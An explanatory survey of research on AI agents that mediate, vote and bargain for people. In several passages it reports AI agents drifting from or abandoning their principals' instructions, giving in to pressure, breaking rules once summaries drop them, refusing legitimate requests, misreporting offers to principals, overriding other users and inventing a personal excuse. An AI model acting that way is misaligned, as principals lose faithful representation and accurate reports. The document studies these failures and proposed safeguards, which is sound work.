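The PoliCon judge compares a draft with what a party wants, but never with what the party gets if the draft fails. Even a party that wants no resolution can receive a high score, because the judge's guidelines reward a draft that resolves an opponent's concerns.

*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* builds the fallback into the method. It treats every possible text as a point in a space, where nearby points have similar meanings. Each agent has an ideal text, and the current law or document, the status quo, is a point too. An agent accepts a proposal p if

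d(ideal, p) < d(ideal, status quo),

where d is the distance between two texts. At the start, each agent is a coalition of one. A mediator picks two coalitions and proposes a text between them, closer to the larger one. Members who accept it form a new coalition, and the process repeats until one coalition has a majority.

In the paper's example, the ideal texts of agents A, B and C are at distances 9, 6 and 8 from the status quo. B's and C's ideals are only 2 apart, so the mediator proposes a text at distance 1 from each. Both accept, which makes a majority, so the process stops without the mediator consulting A. A's ideal is 3 from B's and 5 from C's, which puts the new text 4 from A's ideal, much closer than the status quo. A would therefore have accepted it too, but the process would have stopped at the same point even if the text had been worse for A than the status quo.

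The rule also makes agents easy to satisfy. B accepts any text less than 6 away from its ideal, even if its current coalition's text is only 1 away. The paper suggests, as a later refinement, having agents compare proposals with their coalition's current text.

To test the method on language, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write ideal sentences about global warming, each at most 15 words long. Software converted each sentence into 512 numbers and used them to measure the distances between sentences. A majority formed after about five steps on average when GPT-3.5 wrote ten compromises at each step and the software chose the one nearest the target point. It took 7.5 steps with one compromise per step, and about 42 with random sentences.

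Generating several drafts and choosing among them saves time. But the random sentences also won majorities eventually, which suggests that the agents would accept almost anything. Some agents had settings that let them accept texts farther from their own positions than the status quo was.

The method also assumes that distance measures preference, which may not always be true, as the paper acknowledges. "Raise the carbon tax" and "scrap the carbon tax" share a subject and most of their words, so software may place them close together, even though few voters would accept one in place of the other.

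A mediator that averages positions also rewards exaggeration. Suppose two equal coalitions have ideal points at 0 and 10 on a line, so the midpoint is 5. If the second coalition claims that its ideal is 20, the midpoint moves to 10, its true ideal. The first coalition will still accept if the status quo is more than 10 from its own ideal. The simulated agents never exaggerated, because the mediator knew their true ideals.

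### Five rounds with a mediator

In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) gave the mediator more realistic material by using agents that stand in for 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties. Each agent draws on one lawmaker's speeches and votes from 2003 to 2023. The mediator wrote statements on 12 projects that Switzerland put to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. It worked within one party at a time, so it had to represent colleagues who disagreed with one another rather than reconcile rival parties.

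Each agent began with a statement of its lawmaker's position, which was tied to the lawmaker's recorded vote and did not change. The mediator, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, then wrote four draft statements of at most 200 tokens (about 150 words) each. Every agent noted what each draft got right, left out or distorted, and gave a one-sentence verdict. Software converted the verdicts into ratings from 1 to 5 by comparing them with five reference sentences. The draft with the highest average rating went forward, and the mediator used the agents' comments on it to write four new ones. This continued for five rounds.

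Gudiño-Rosero grouped each party's lawmakers into factions by their voting records and measured

coverage = factions with an average rating of at least 3.75 ÷ all factions.

Suppose a party has factions of five, four, two and two lawmakers, and a statement satisfies the two largest. Nine of the 13 lawmakers belong to a satisfied faction, but coverage is only 0.5 because it weights all four factions equally.

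The same agents also rated the benchmark, which was the party's own press release on the same project. The table shows how often the mediator's statements had clearly higher coverage than the press release after round five. As a check, Gudiño-Rosero repeated the ratings with a model given the lawmakers' speeches on the project itself. The last column shows how closely the two kinds of rating agreed about the press releases, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

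| Party | Agents using past records | Ratings from speeches | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| FDP (liberal) | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| Die Mitte (centre) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | – |

The mediator beat the press release in 47 of 62 cases with the first method and 29 of 42 with the second, so its overall advantage holds under both. The results for single parties are less reliable. The FDP's result was tied for the mediator's best under the first method but was among its worst under the second. For Die Mitte, the agents' ratings were barely related to those based on what the lawmakers later said.

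The comparison also favours the mediator because it received four rounds of comments from the same agents that would rate its final drafts, while the press officers received none. Press releases also have a different purpose. As Gudiño-Rosero points out, a party may want to project unity, so higher coverage doesn't make a statement a more authentic party position.

These counts describe only the end of the process, so they do not show whether rounds two to five improved on the first draft. Testing that would require comparing coverage in rounds one and five. The evidence for using a mediator at all is better. When each agent wrote its own candidate text instead, coverage was lower in all three parties where Gudiño-Rosero tried this. Giving every faction its own mediator helped the Greens and Die Mitte but not the others.

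Wording can raise coverage without resolving a disagreement. Die Mitte's press release against a proposed climate fund states that the fund could cost up to 9.5 billion francs a year, and that the government already spends about 2 billion on climate protection and the energy transition. The mediator's version also opposes the fund, but it gives no figures and calls for measures that are "targeted, efficient, transparent, and legally accountable". A lawmaker who wants to spend 3 billion and one who wants to spend nothing more could both agree with that. Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges that such statements can hide disputes voters need to see, and proposes that future versions list where the lawmakers disagree.

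### Making rules for nobody

In *NomicLaw*, agents propose rules and vote on them without a mediator. They represent nobody, so changing a vote can't count as capitulation. Their only incentive is points, and the scoring rewards deadlock. If five agents all vote for their own proposals, each gets 5 points, 25 in total, whereas if one proposal wins, its author gets 10. In groups of five copies of the same model, Llama 2 voted for its own proposal 87% of the time. In groups of ten different models, no model did so more than 44% of the time, but 30 of 120 rounds still ended without a winner.

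The paper credits diversity with making agents less self-centred and less closely tied to one another, but the mixed groups were also twice as large, and group size fully explains one of its measures. Agents used 0.25 of the possible voting links in groups of five and 0.11 in groups of ten. One vote per agent produces those shares, 1/4 and 1/9, whatever the agents think of each other.

### From a high score to a real majority

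PoliCon provides the best evidence that a model judge can predict votes. Zhang and colleagues had their judge score about 41,800 pairs of a party and a resolution the European Parliament had voted on. The scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the parties' votes.

But the judge could infer much about how a party voted from the tone of its stance, without working out whether the resolution served the party. DeepSeek-R1 had written the stances from the debates, using a prompt that included the party's vote and prescribed wording to match, such as "strongly supports" for high support and "rejects" for low.

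A second check avoids this problem by using drafts that models wrote and no parliament voted on. Twenty people with backgrounds in AI or law scored 100 of these drafts, and the judge's scores differed from theirs by 1.61 points on average. That is a large error when the average draft is so close to the two-thirds threshold, though errors in different directions partly cancel when several parties vote. Another limitation is that the annotators estimated how well a draft suited a party, which is easier than deciding whether to vote for it.

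Parties don't usually split their votes in proportion to how much they like a text, either. If every party in the milk example voted as a bloc, the EPP and GUE/NGL would contribute 40% of the seats and the EFD none. Support would be 90% with the Greens and 40% without them, so the judge's 60% could not occur.

Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, test whether language models can predict how individual members voted from limited information about them. They note that language models have a consistent left-leaning bias, which could lead a model judging a draft to misread what right-wing parties will accept. Even a model that predicted the votes accurately might misjudge a draft written by a model, because those votes were on texts that politicians had negotiated, and a model's draft may fail in ways those texts do not.

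PoliCon's source data could support a harder test of the judge. An issue typically goes through more than ten rounds of revision and voting in the European Parliament, but Zhang and colleagues kept only the final vote. They could give the judge an earlier version and the final one, along with party stances written by someone who had not seen the votes, and check whether it can tell which version each party supported more. A judge that fails this test probably can't tell whether a new compromise would win over any party.

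The promises in a draft also have to be kept after the vote. The milk resolution promised a €600 million fund and mental health programmes for farmers, and the judge gave credit for such promises as soon as they appeared in the text. In PoliCon, no party can withhold the money later or lose anything if another party does. Real legislators who doubt that a promise will be kept may vote against a text that meets all their demands. To find out how much this matters, researchers would have to show the drafts to legislators or their staff and ask how they would vote, as well as how well the text reflects their views.

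## When agents drift from their instructions

A compromise can win a majority because an agent has stopped insisting on what its principal wanted. This drift has several possible causes. The agent's instructions may lose influence as the transcript grows, or software may delete them to save space. The agent may imitate what it has just read or done. It may give way under pressure from other agents, or fall back on habits from its training, such as agreeableness. Researchers have tested several of these causes, though mainly in trading, coding and question-answering rather than politics.

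### A fund manager with two goals

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent was instructed either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the available stocks forced a choice between the two. Over 30 trading quarters, the agents received news stories and emails from clients and staff arguing for the other goal, none of which ordered them to change.

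If φ is the share of the budget that an agent invests in line with its goal, the drift score is

φ without pressure − φ with pressure,

or zero if that is negative. An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly without pressure and 60% with it scores 0.2.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A stronger prompt, which called the goal the agent's only one and told it to ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift. Some of the original drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a loose instruction, since a human manager told to maximise profits might also listen when clients complained about pollution.

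Changing course was harder for the agents than resisting pressure. In another version, which used the stronger prompt, they had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to cutting emissions and sell their most polluting stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of seeking profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes kept stocks it should have sold. The agents were generally worse at selling the wrong stocks than at buying the right ones. A bargaining agent might similarly leave a harmful clause in a draft even if it would never have proposed that clause itself.

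To find the cause of drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift mostly stayed low, so distance from the instructions was not enough to produce it. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random text. Drift rose as these replies accumulated, which suggests that agents imitate their own past behaviour. However, an agent that copied random text could not trade at all, which counted as maximum drift, so the test is weaker evidence that imitation pulls an agent towards a rival goal. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

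*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a similar result from a simulated vending-machine business. Every model broke down in some runs and rarely recovered, but the breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the model's working memory was.

### Inheriting another agent's mistakes

Newer models drifted much less under the same pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading simulation with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted in 30 quarters.

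The researchers then had each model take over a fund from GPT-4o mini after GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal. The new model saw the original goal and the whole transcript. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Versions of Claude and Gemini that reasoned at length usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered fully. In a harder version with a long temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did so consistently.

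All the models in the first takeover test inherited the same GPT-4o mini transcript, so the result may depend on that transcript. Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the prompt specified that the budget included stocks the fund already owned. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first, most models recovered from a bad transcript, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund.

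Still, the finding matters for political agents, which often must read long records of what others have done. An agent that joins a negotiation halfway through may treat earlier concessions as normal practice, even if its own instructions forbid them.

Training can also make some instructions harder to follow than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and twelve tasks, and placed comments in the code that argued against the rule. GPT-5 mini at first followed a rule that put speed ahead of security, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in every run. It drifted little when the rule put security first. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model behind the Stanford agents, rarely broke a rule without pressure from the comments, but under pressure it broke rules that conflicted with privacy or security.

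The experiment covers only safety-related values. The comments also accumulated as the transcript grew, so the experiment does not separate the effect of pressure from that of length. The result is consistent with the debates in which models prompted to argue as partisans moved towards their own opinions. A principal whose views conflict with a model's training may therefore need stronger safeguards than one whose views match it.

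### Instructions that vanish or arrive in pieces

When a conversation gets long, software often replaces the older part with a summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether standing rules survive this. Each agent received a rule early on, such as never to email anyone outside the company, then did routine work, and finally got a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, broke the rule when they had the full history, but after one summary they broke it in 30% of cases.

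The summary had usually left the rule out. In a sample of 81 cases, agents broke the rule in none of the 18 where it had survived and in 40% of the 63 where it had not. Length alone did not explain this. One model, GLM-5.1, always obeyed a visible rule in a transcript of 5,900 tokens, but broke it 60% of the time when Chen removed the rule from a summary. (Negotiations can run much longer than that, so this does not rule out an effect of length.)

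Violations rose most for rules specific to one organisation, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms that models learn in training. "Never trade away the clinic" is one of these vulnerable rules. But rules in the protected opening prompt survived summarising, and the Stanford students' answers were in their agents' prompts, so this failure probably did not affect those agents.

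Agents may also drift from prohibitions more than from requirements. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tracked compliance with both kinds of rule over 25 turns. Compliance with one prohibition fell from 73% to 20% in a Mistral model and from 60% to 10% in Qwen 3.5, while both models kept following most of the requirements. However, compliance with nearly all the other prohibitions stayed above 85% in those two models, so the contrast depends heavily on one rule.

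A principal can cause a related problem by giving instructions bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split ordinary tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. Across 15 models and six types of task, scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. The best results for a given task fell only moderately, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.

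The next table gives average scores out of 100 on four types of task, including tests of two ways to repeat the instructions.

| How the model received the instructions | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| The same pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One per turn, with a full restatement at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

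The second row shows that splitting up the wording did little harm. The models did badly because they guessed at missing details, produced an answer too early and then held on to it. Repeating the earlier pieces at every turn recovered 31% of GPT-4o mini's loss and 18% of GPT-4o's.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, arguing that the models keep their ability but misunderstand what the user intends. In either case, the models did not start with a complete mandate, so they did not abandon one. The experiment is more like a principal mentioning the clinic on Monday and its opening date on Thursday, after the agent has settled on a plan.

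### Pressure and tedious work

An agent can remember its instructions and still give way. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a car owner who tells her agent she would accept no less than $12,000. A buyer offers $11,500 and threatens to leave, and the agent agrees. This is capitulation, since the buyer has offered nothing new.

Li and Shi tested 13 models on 36 such situations, each with three different prompts. Nine models failed their principals in at most 19.5% of cases. Three failed in more than half, mainly because they refused legitimate requests, such as a principal asking for a summary of her own notes. The score combines leaked secrets, bad concessions and unnecessary refusals, so it does not show how often models gave in.

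Li and Shi attribute the problem to training that rewards a model for pleasing whoever it is talking to. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, also suggest that agreeableness may cause early concessions. This is plausible, and Arike and colleagues noticed that pressure worked better when it appealed to helpfulness than when it made blunt demands. But none of these studies compared otherwise identical models with and without that training. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* conjectures that errors also become more likely as a conversation grows, which would make continued bargaining less valuable. It proposes measuring error rates round by round but does not do so.

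The work an agent does before a negotiation might matter too. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Imas, Hall and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro summarise technical documents in 3,680 sessions. A simulated manager accepted half of the agents' work quickly, with clear feedback, and sent the rest back for five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong. The researchers also varied the agents' pay, how polite the manager was and whether agents that performed poorly might be shut down. Each agent then answered a survey of political attitudes.

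Agents that had done the repetitive work expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system. The shift was roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 2–5% of the range. Claude was the only model that also became more supportive of redistribution and trade unions. Pay and treatment made no large difference. In a follow-up with 320 sessions, agents wrote notes for future copies of themselves. Copies that read notes from the repetitive work expressed similar attitudes, even though their own work was easy.

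Imas and colleagues caution that the agents may have been playing the role of a frustrated worker, and that some recognised they were in an experiment. The agents also weren't representing a principal's political views, and they answered a survey instead of casting votes. The study therefore shows that tedious work can change what an agent says about politics when nobody has told it what to think. The researchers could test whether such work also makes agents represent a principal less faithfully by assigning them a principal's positions, giving half of them the repetitive work and then having them all vote.

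### Three reasonable concessions

Suppose A tells her agent never to trade away the clinic, which is worth 5 points to her. The bill provides a grant, starts construction in year one and requires the council to pay any costs the grant does not cover. B's agent asks for three changes and offers A something worth 1 point in return for each. The only direct loss to A is 1 point for a later start.

| Latest change to the deal | What A gets in return | Value if the agent adds up the changes | Actual value to A |
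|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 | 5 |
| Construction starts in year three | A bus stop | 5 | 5 |
| The grant expires after year two | Road repairs | 6 | 6 |
| The council no longer covers extra costs | A playground | 7 | 3 |

A would still get a clinic after any one or two of these changes. With all three, construction starts after the grant expires, and nobody has to pay for it. The agent has traded the clinic for a bus stop, some road repairs and a playground, while calculating that the deal was getting better.

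*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In the first, the goal is missing from the later text. In the second, the goal is still there, but the agent loses the connection between it and the thing it concerns. The agent here might have mentioned the clinic in every message but failed to connect it with a clause about when a grant expires. Repeating "protect the clinic" might not help, because the agent already treats the clinic as protected.

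A should judge whether this is a legitimate compromise by comparing the whole package with her original mandate. Her instruction was absolute, so the deal violates it even though 3 points is better than her fallback of 0. If she had told the agent only that the clinic was worth 5 points, and the original bill had no chance of passing, the same deal could be a good compromise.

If A changed her instructions during the talks, the latest version counts. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on someone's behalf, has a separate category for deals that meet an old limit but not the new one. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the goal in the prompt after 15 quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal.

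A can test whether the transcript caused the bad decision by giving fresh copies of the agent the mandate and the final package, but not the transcript. She should run this several times, because a model's answers vary. If 18 of 20 fresh copies reject the package and 18 of 20 copies with the transcript accept it, something in the transcript changed the decision. If the fresh copies also accept, the agent probably misunderstood the clauses or the mandate from the beginning.

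The transcript may also contain a good reason to depart from the instruction, such as evidence that a bus to an existing clinic would serve more patients. Another set of copies should get the new facts in neutral language, without the appeals and repeated demands. If these copies also accept, the facts were enough to persuade them. A would still have to decide whether she wanted an agent that could set aside an absolute instruction for such a reason. The same test might have shown why one Stanford agent changed its vote.

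### What keeps an agent to its mandate

Several of the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested withstood direct pressure but still inherited drift from a weaker agent's transcript.

Of the simple remedies, repeating the exact rule has the strongest experimental support. When Chen had the software restore the rule after each summary, violations fell from 30% to zero. In a separate test, agents with the repeated rule completed 99% of permitted actions, so they had not simply become reluctant to act. The rule took only about 47 tokens. But the method needs a rule that someone can write down, and it was less effective for the piecemeal instructions in Laban and Hayashi's study. It can also keep an agent following wording that no longer fits the negotiation.

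A written list of priorities and limits would make the mandate clearer. A could replace "never trade away the clinic" with "accept no package unless the clinic has guaranteed funding and opens by year four". The evidence that clearer wording helps is mixed. It made a large difference to GPT-5-mini in the trading simulation but little to most other models. Li and Shi also wrote seven ranked rules of loyalty, which held Claude Sonnet's failure rate to 19.4%. But across their tests, changes that reduced leaks tended to increase unnecessary refusals. An agent with a long list of limits may turn down a deal its principal would have liked.

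Limits in code do not depend on the model's memory or resistance to pressure. They would have stopped agents in the five-party game from accepting packages below their own thresholds. But a points threshold would not have saved the clinic, because the final deal was worth 3 points and the fallback 0. The code would have to check that the deal requires either construction to start before the grant expires or the council to pay. However, this check would also block an unexpected offer to build a hospital for A instead.

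Albayaydh and Zhao tested software that checks each negotiating message before delivery. These checks made outcomes less variable in both models they tried. A fixed format for offers also raised the agreement rate to 100%, but free conversation had already reached about 97% with one model and 93% with the other. With 30 trials per condition, the difference is only one or two negotiations. Their attempt at a three-party task succeeded only 4.2% of the time, so the approach has not yet been shown to work in anything like a legislature.

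If A had to approve a package before a binding vote, she could catch a bad one that no rule had anticipated and accept a good one that broke a rule. None of these experiments measured how often people would notice a bad package. She would also need an accurate account of the deal. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* records cases in which an agent asks its principal to approve an amount that the other side has not offered. A should therefore see the full text of the deal next to her mandate, not only the agent's summary. Waiting for her answer takes time, and other parties cannot rely on the agent's yes until she approves. She could not have kept up in a chamber like Stanford's, which polled agents every three seconds.

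Readable logs restrict the agent least, because they leave every decision to it. They can reveal drift when an agent writes openly about its goal. In the hardest version of the trading simulation, GPT-4o mini usually described a goal that conflicted with its instructions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. But someone has to read the logs in time. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift can build up through actions that each look plausible, and a check at the end may find it only after much of the work is done. It proposes a second agent that watches and corrects the first during the task, so the principal has to trust the second agent's judgement as well.

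Some changes may also be hard for a reader to detect. In the workload study, the notes that shifted attitudes described the agents' working conditions but rarely mentioned politics, so a principal who checked them for political bias could easily have approved them.

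## Agents that bargain for real people

People need to know how much each part of a deal matters to them before they approve it, but few have ever put numbers on this. Most of the agents described so far worked from scores that a researcher had written, so their failures were easy to spot. Real people can only partly describe what they want, and an agent bargaining for them has to work out the rest.

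### A market in second-hand goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company ran among its staff in San Francisco. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each, asking what they would sell, what they wanted to buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agents should behave. The answers shaped the prompt for each person's agent. Everyone had $100 to spend, which they received as a gift card after the experiment, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

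The agents traded in Slack, the company's messaging software. A program gave them turns in random order, and on each turn an agent could list an item, bid for someone else's or close a deal. Offers had no fixed format, and the agents could not consult their owners. The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. The owners then met and handed over the goods. The agents were therefore bargaining over things with real value, unlike the Stanford agents, whose tokens were worthless after the last vote.

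The agents worked from very little information, which led to mistakes. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. It had judged his taste correctly but missed that a second snowboard would be worth much less to him. Political packages can have the same problem when the value of one project depends on whether another goes ahead. Another agent, arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply and blamed a recent house move that it had made up. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. An agent that invented details of a constituent's life to win sympathy in a legislature would do more damage.

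### What a stronger model was worth

Anthropic ran four versions of this market at the same time with the same people. In two of them, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller model that the Stanford agents used. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants learned which one after answering a survey about all four.

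A person represented by Opus completed about two more deals than the same person represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. In one case, a seller's Opus agent got $65 for a broken folding bicycle that a Haiku agent sold to the same buyer for $38.

The 69 people in the real market made 186 deals, with two people to a deal, so each person took part in 5.4 on average. At about $2.50 a deal, a weaker agent would cost its owner roughly $14, not counting the deals it failed to make. Anthropic also reports that the average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the effect of the buyer's model on the price of a given item, so much of it probably comes from differences in the items sold.

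A higher price moves money from one owner to another without creating joint value. Extra deals could create some, but the totals give no sign that stronger agents increased trade overall. The four markets produced 782 deals. If the second all-Opus market had about as many as the 186 in the real one, the two mixed markets averaged (782 − 372) ÷ 2 = 205, slightly more than the all-Opus markets. The Opus agents may have made deals that other agents would otherwise have made.

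### Model or instructions?

Some owners asked for a tough negotiator. One told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggression, then compared their results with everyone else's. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.

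| Result | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points (p = 0.057) | +5.2 points (p = 0.43) |
| Price the owner gets when selling | +$2.68 (p = 0.030) | about +$1 (p = 0.275) |
| Price the owner pays when buying | −$2.45 (p = 0.015) | +$0.56 (p = 0.778) |

Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item before any adjustment, but they had also asked for about $26 more. The table shows the difference after Anthropic adjusted for asking price.

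Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions. The evidence that the model mattered is good, because chance decided who got which one, but the evidence that instructions didn't matter is weaker. The two estimates in the first row are almost the same size, but the second is less certain, with a 95% interval of roughly −8 to +18 points, calculated from its p-value. For aggressive buyers, the interval runs from about $3 less to about $4.50 more, so a saving as large as the one from Opus is still possible. People also chose their own instructions, and those who like to haggle may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

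A second experiment addressed this problem by deliberately varying the instructions. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Anthropic later reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did.

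NDTV Profit reports, citing the Financial Times, that agents told to negotiate ruthlessly did slightly better. More cooperative agents sometimes took a book their owner liked less so that everybody would get one.

Giving up points to help a colleague is a loss for the agent's owner only if the owner doesn't mind leaving that colleague without a book. Suppose A's agent can take her first choice, worth 10 to her, and leave C with nothing, or take her second choice, worth 8, and leave C a book worth 6. The second option gives A 2 points fewer and C 6 more. The employee who wanted to seem nice would want the agent to choose it, but the one who wanted to lowball would lose points he hadn't agreed to give up. An interviewer therefore has to ask how much the owner cares about other people's results, because an agent cannot work that out from a list of favourite books.

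### What the agents did not know

The participants also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could test how well their agents understood them. NDTV Profit writes that the owners gave these rankings to their agents, but Anthropic says the agents saw only the chat. An agent put about 27 of the 45 possible pairs of books (61%) in the same order as its owner, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing.

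Anthropic calls this result surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It is close to the 62% that the Stanford agents scored on yes-or-no votes. It needs a baseline for the same reason, because an agent that knew only which books are popular would probably beat 50% too.

Every pair also counts equally in the percentage. Confusing the owner's fourth and fifth choices does her very little harm, but an agent that confuses her first and tenth could trade away the book she most wanted. For bargaining, a better score would weight each mistake by how much the owner would mind it.

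Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their owners. In the five-party game of Sarker and colleagues, by contrast, every agent had an exact score sheet, but many still accepted bad packages or rejected good ones. Swapping books is easier because two agents can complete an exchange without anyone else's vote. Agents in a legislature are likely to face both difficulties, knowing too little about the people they represent and misjudging the packages on offer.

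### Who writes the instructions

*Agentic Interactions* (2026) tested whether bargaining results become more equal when everyone has access to the same model. In an experimental market, some people wrote their own instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf, while others negotiated directly with each other. The agents' results were at least as spread out as the people's.

The researchers then matched the same agents with many different opponents to see whether any did well only against weak ones. If an agent does well against most opponents, something in its instructions is probably responsible. Agents whose instructions came from the same person got similar results from one opponent to the next, and who had written the instructions often mattered more than the information the agents had.

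The agents had no information about who wrote their prompts, yet the writers' gender and personality helped to predict how well the agents did. The writers' habits must have affected the agents through the wording of the prompts. Sometimes the pattern was the reverse of the one in negotiations between people. Bargaining through agents could therefore help a group that usually does badly face to face, and could cost another group its usual advantage.

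The paper uses the term "machine fluency" for the ability to write instructions that make an agent pursue what its author wants. People differed in this ability, so two legislators with the same model and the same priorities could still get unequal representation. A legislator who lacks it may not realise anything is wrong, because the agent follows her instructions exactly.

These findings seem to contradict Anthropic's, and the company acknowledges some tension with this research, which it cites as Imas, Lee and Misra (2025). One possible explanation is that Anthropic's employees did not write their own prompts. Claude interviewed them, asked follow-up questions and used the answers, which may have made up for differences in how well they could instruct a model. They also all worked for an AI company, so even the least skilled were probably better at it than most people. Researchers could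 test whether interviews narrow the gap in results by randomly assigning people either to write their own instructions or to be interviewed.

### From goods to votes

The buyers and sellers had a protection that voters lack, because both owners' agents had to agree to an exchange, and it did not affect anyone else's belongings. A less capable agent could sell its owner's bicycle for too little, but the other agents could not outvote the owner and take it. In the council example, A and B can harm C without her agreement.

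In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks in which several simulated users had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted, and larger teams sometimes stalled.

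This does not mean that a council should use a single agent. An agent that serves everyone has to decide whose request gives way, so it has the same power as a mediator who drafts the only text, and nobody is there to protect C. People ordering dinner together also want much the same outcome, while legislators often do not. Paliskara and colleagues found smaller remedies that would let everyone keep their own agent. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results when agents shared a budget. In the food orders, it helped to stop agents from ordering until they had read their messages. A legislature could similarly refuse to record an agent's vote until the agent had read the latest amendment.

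Personal agents that run on the same model may also share its opinions, as the trustee experiment of Fulay and colleagues suggested. Such a bias matters more in a legislature, where it could change a law, than in a book exchange, where at worst someone gets a dull book. A constituent might not object to her agent's vote, because it would come with a sensible-sounding reason.

### Why satisfaction is a poor measure

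Participants in Project Deal were broadly satisfied. Most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Of the 28 people who were represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

With only 28 people, the survey could easily have missed a real preference. The result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had chosen Opus. If 61% of people in general preferred Opus, as in this sample, a survey of 28 would find 20 or more who did only about one time in six. The participants may also have noticed the difference without caring much, since someone who wanted a bicycle would probably rather pay $3 too much for one than get a good price on a lamp.

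The fairness ratings are also hard to interpret. People rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The ratings averaged 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for those made by Haiku. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 unfair to the seller, a deal unfair to a Haiku buyer would lower the average and a deal unfair to a Haiku seller would raise it. The average could then stay at 4 even if people thought both deals were unfair to Haiku.

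A more serious problem is that an agent can influence the opinion its principal later uses to judge it. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, a Russian news report, describes an Anthropic experiment with 50 professional data analysts. They used Claude to study whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand its advisory programme, and made four choices between two reasonable methods as they worked. A coin toss secretly decided which method the agent argued for, and the agent was not allowed to mislead the analysts.

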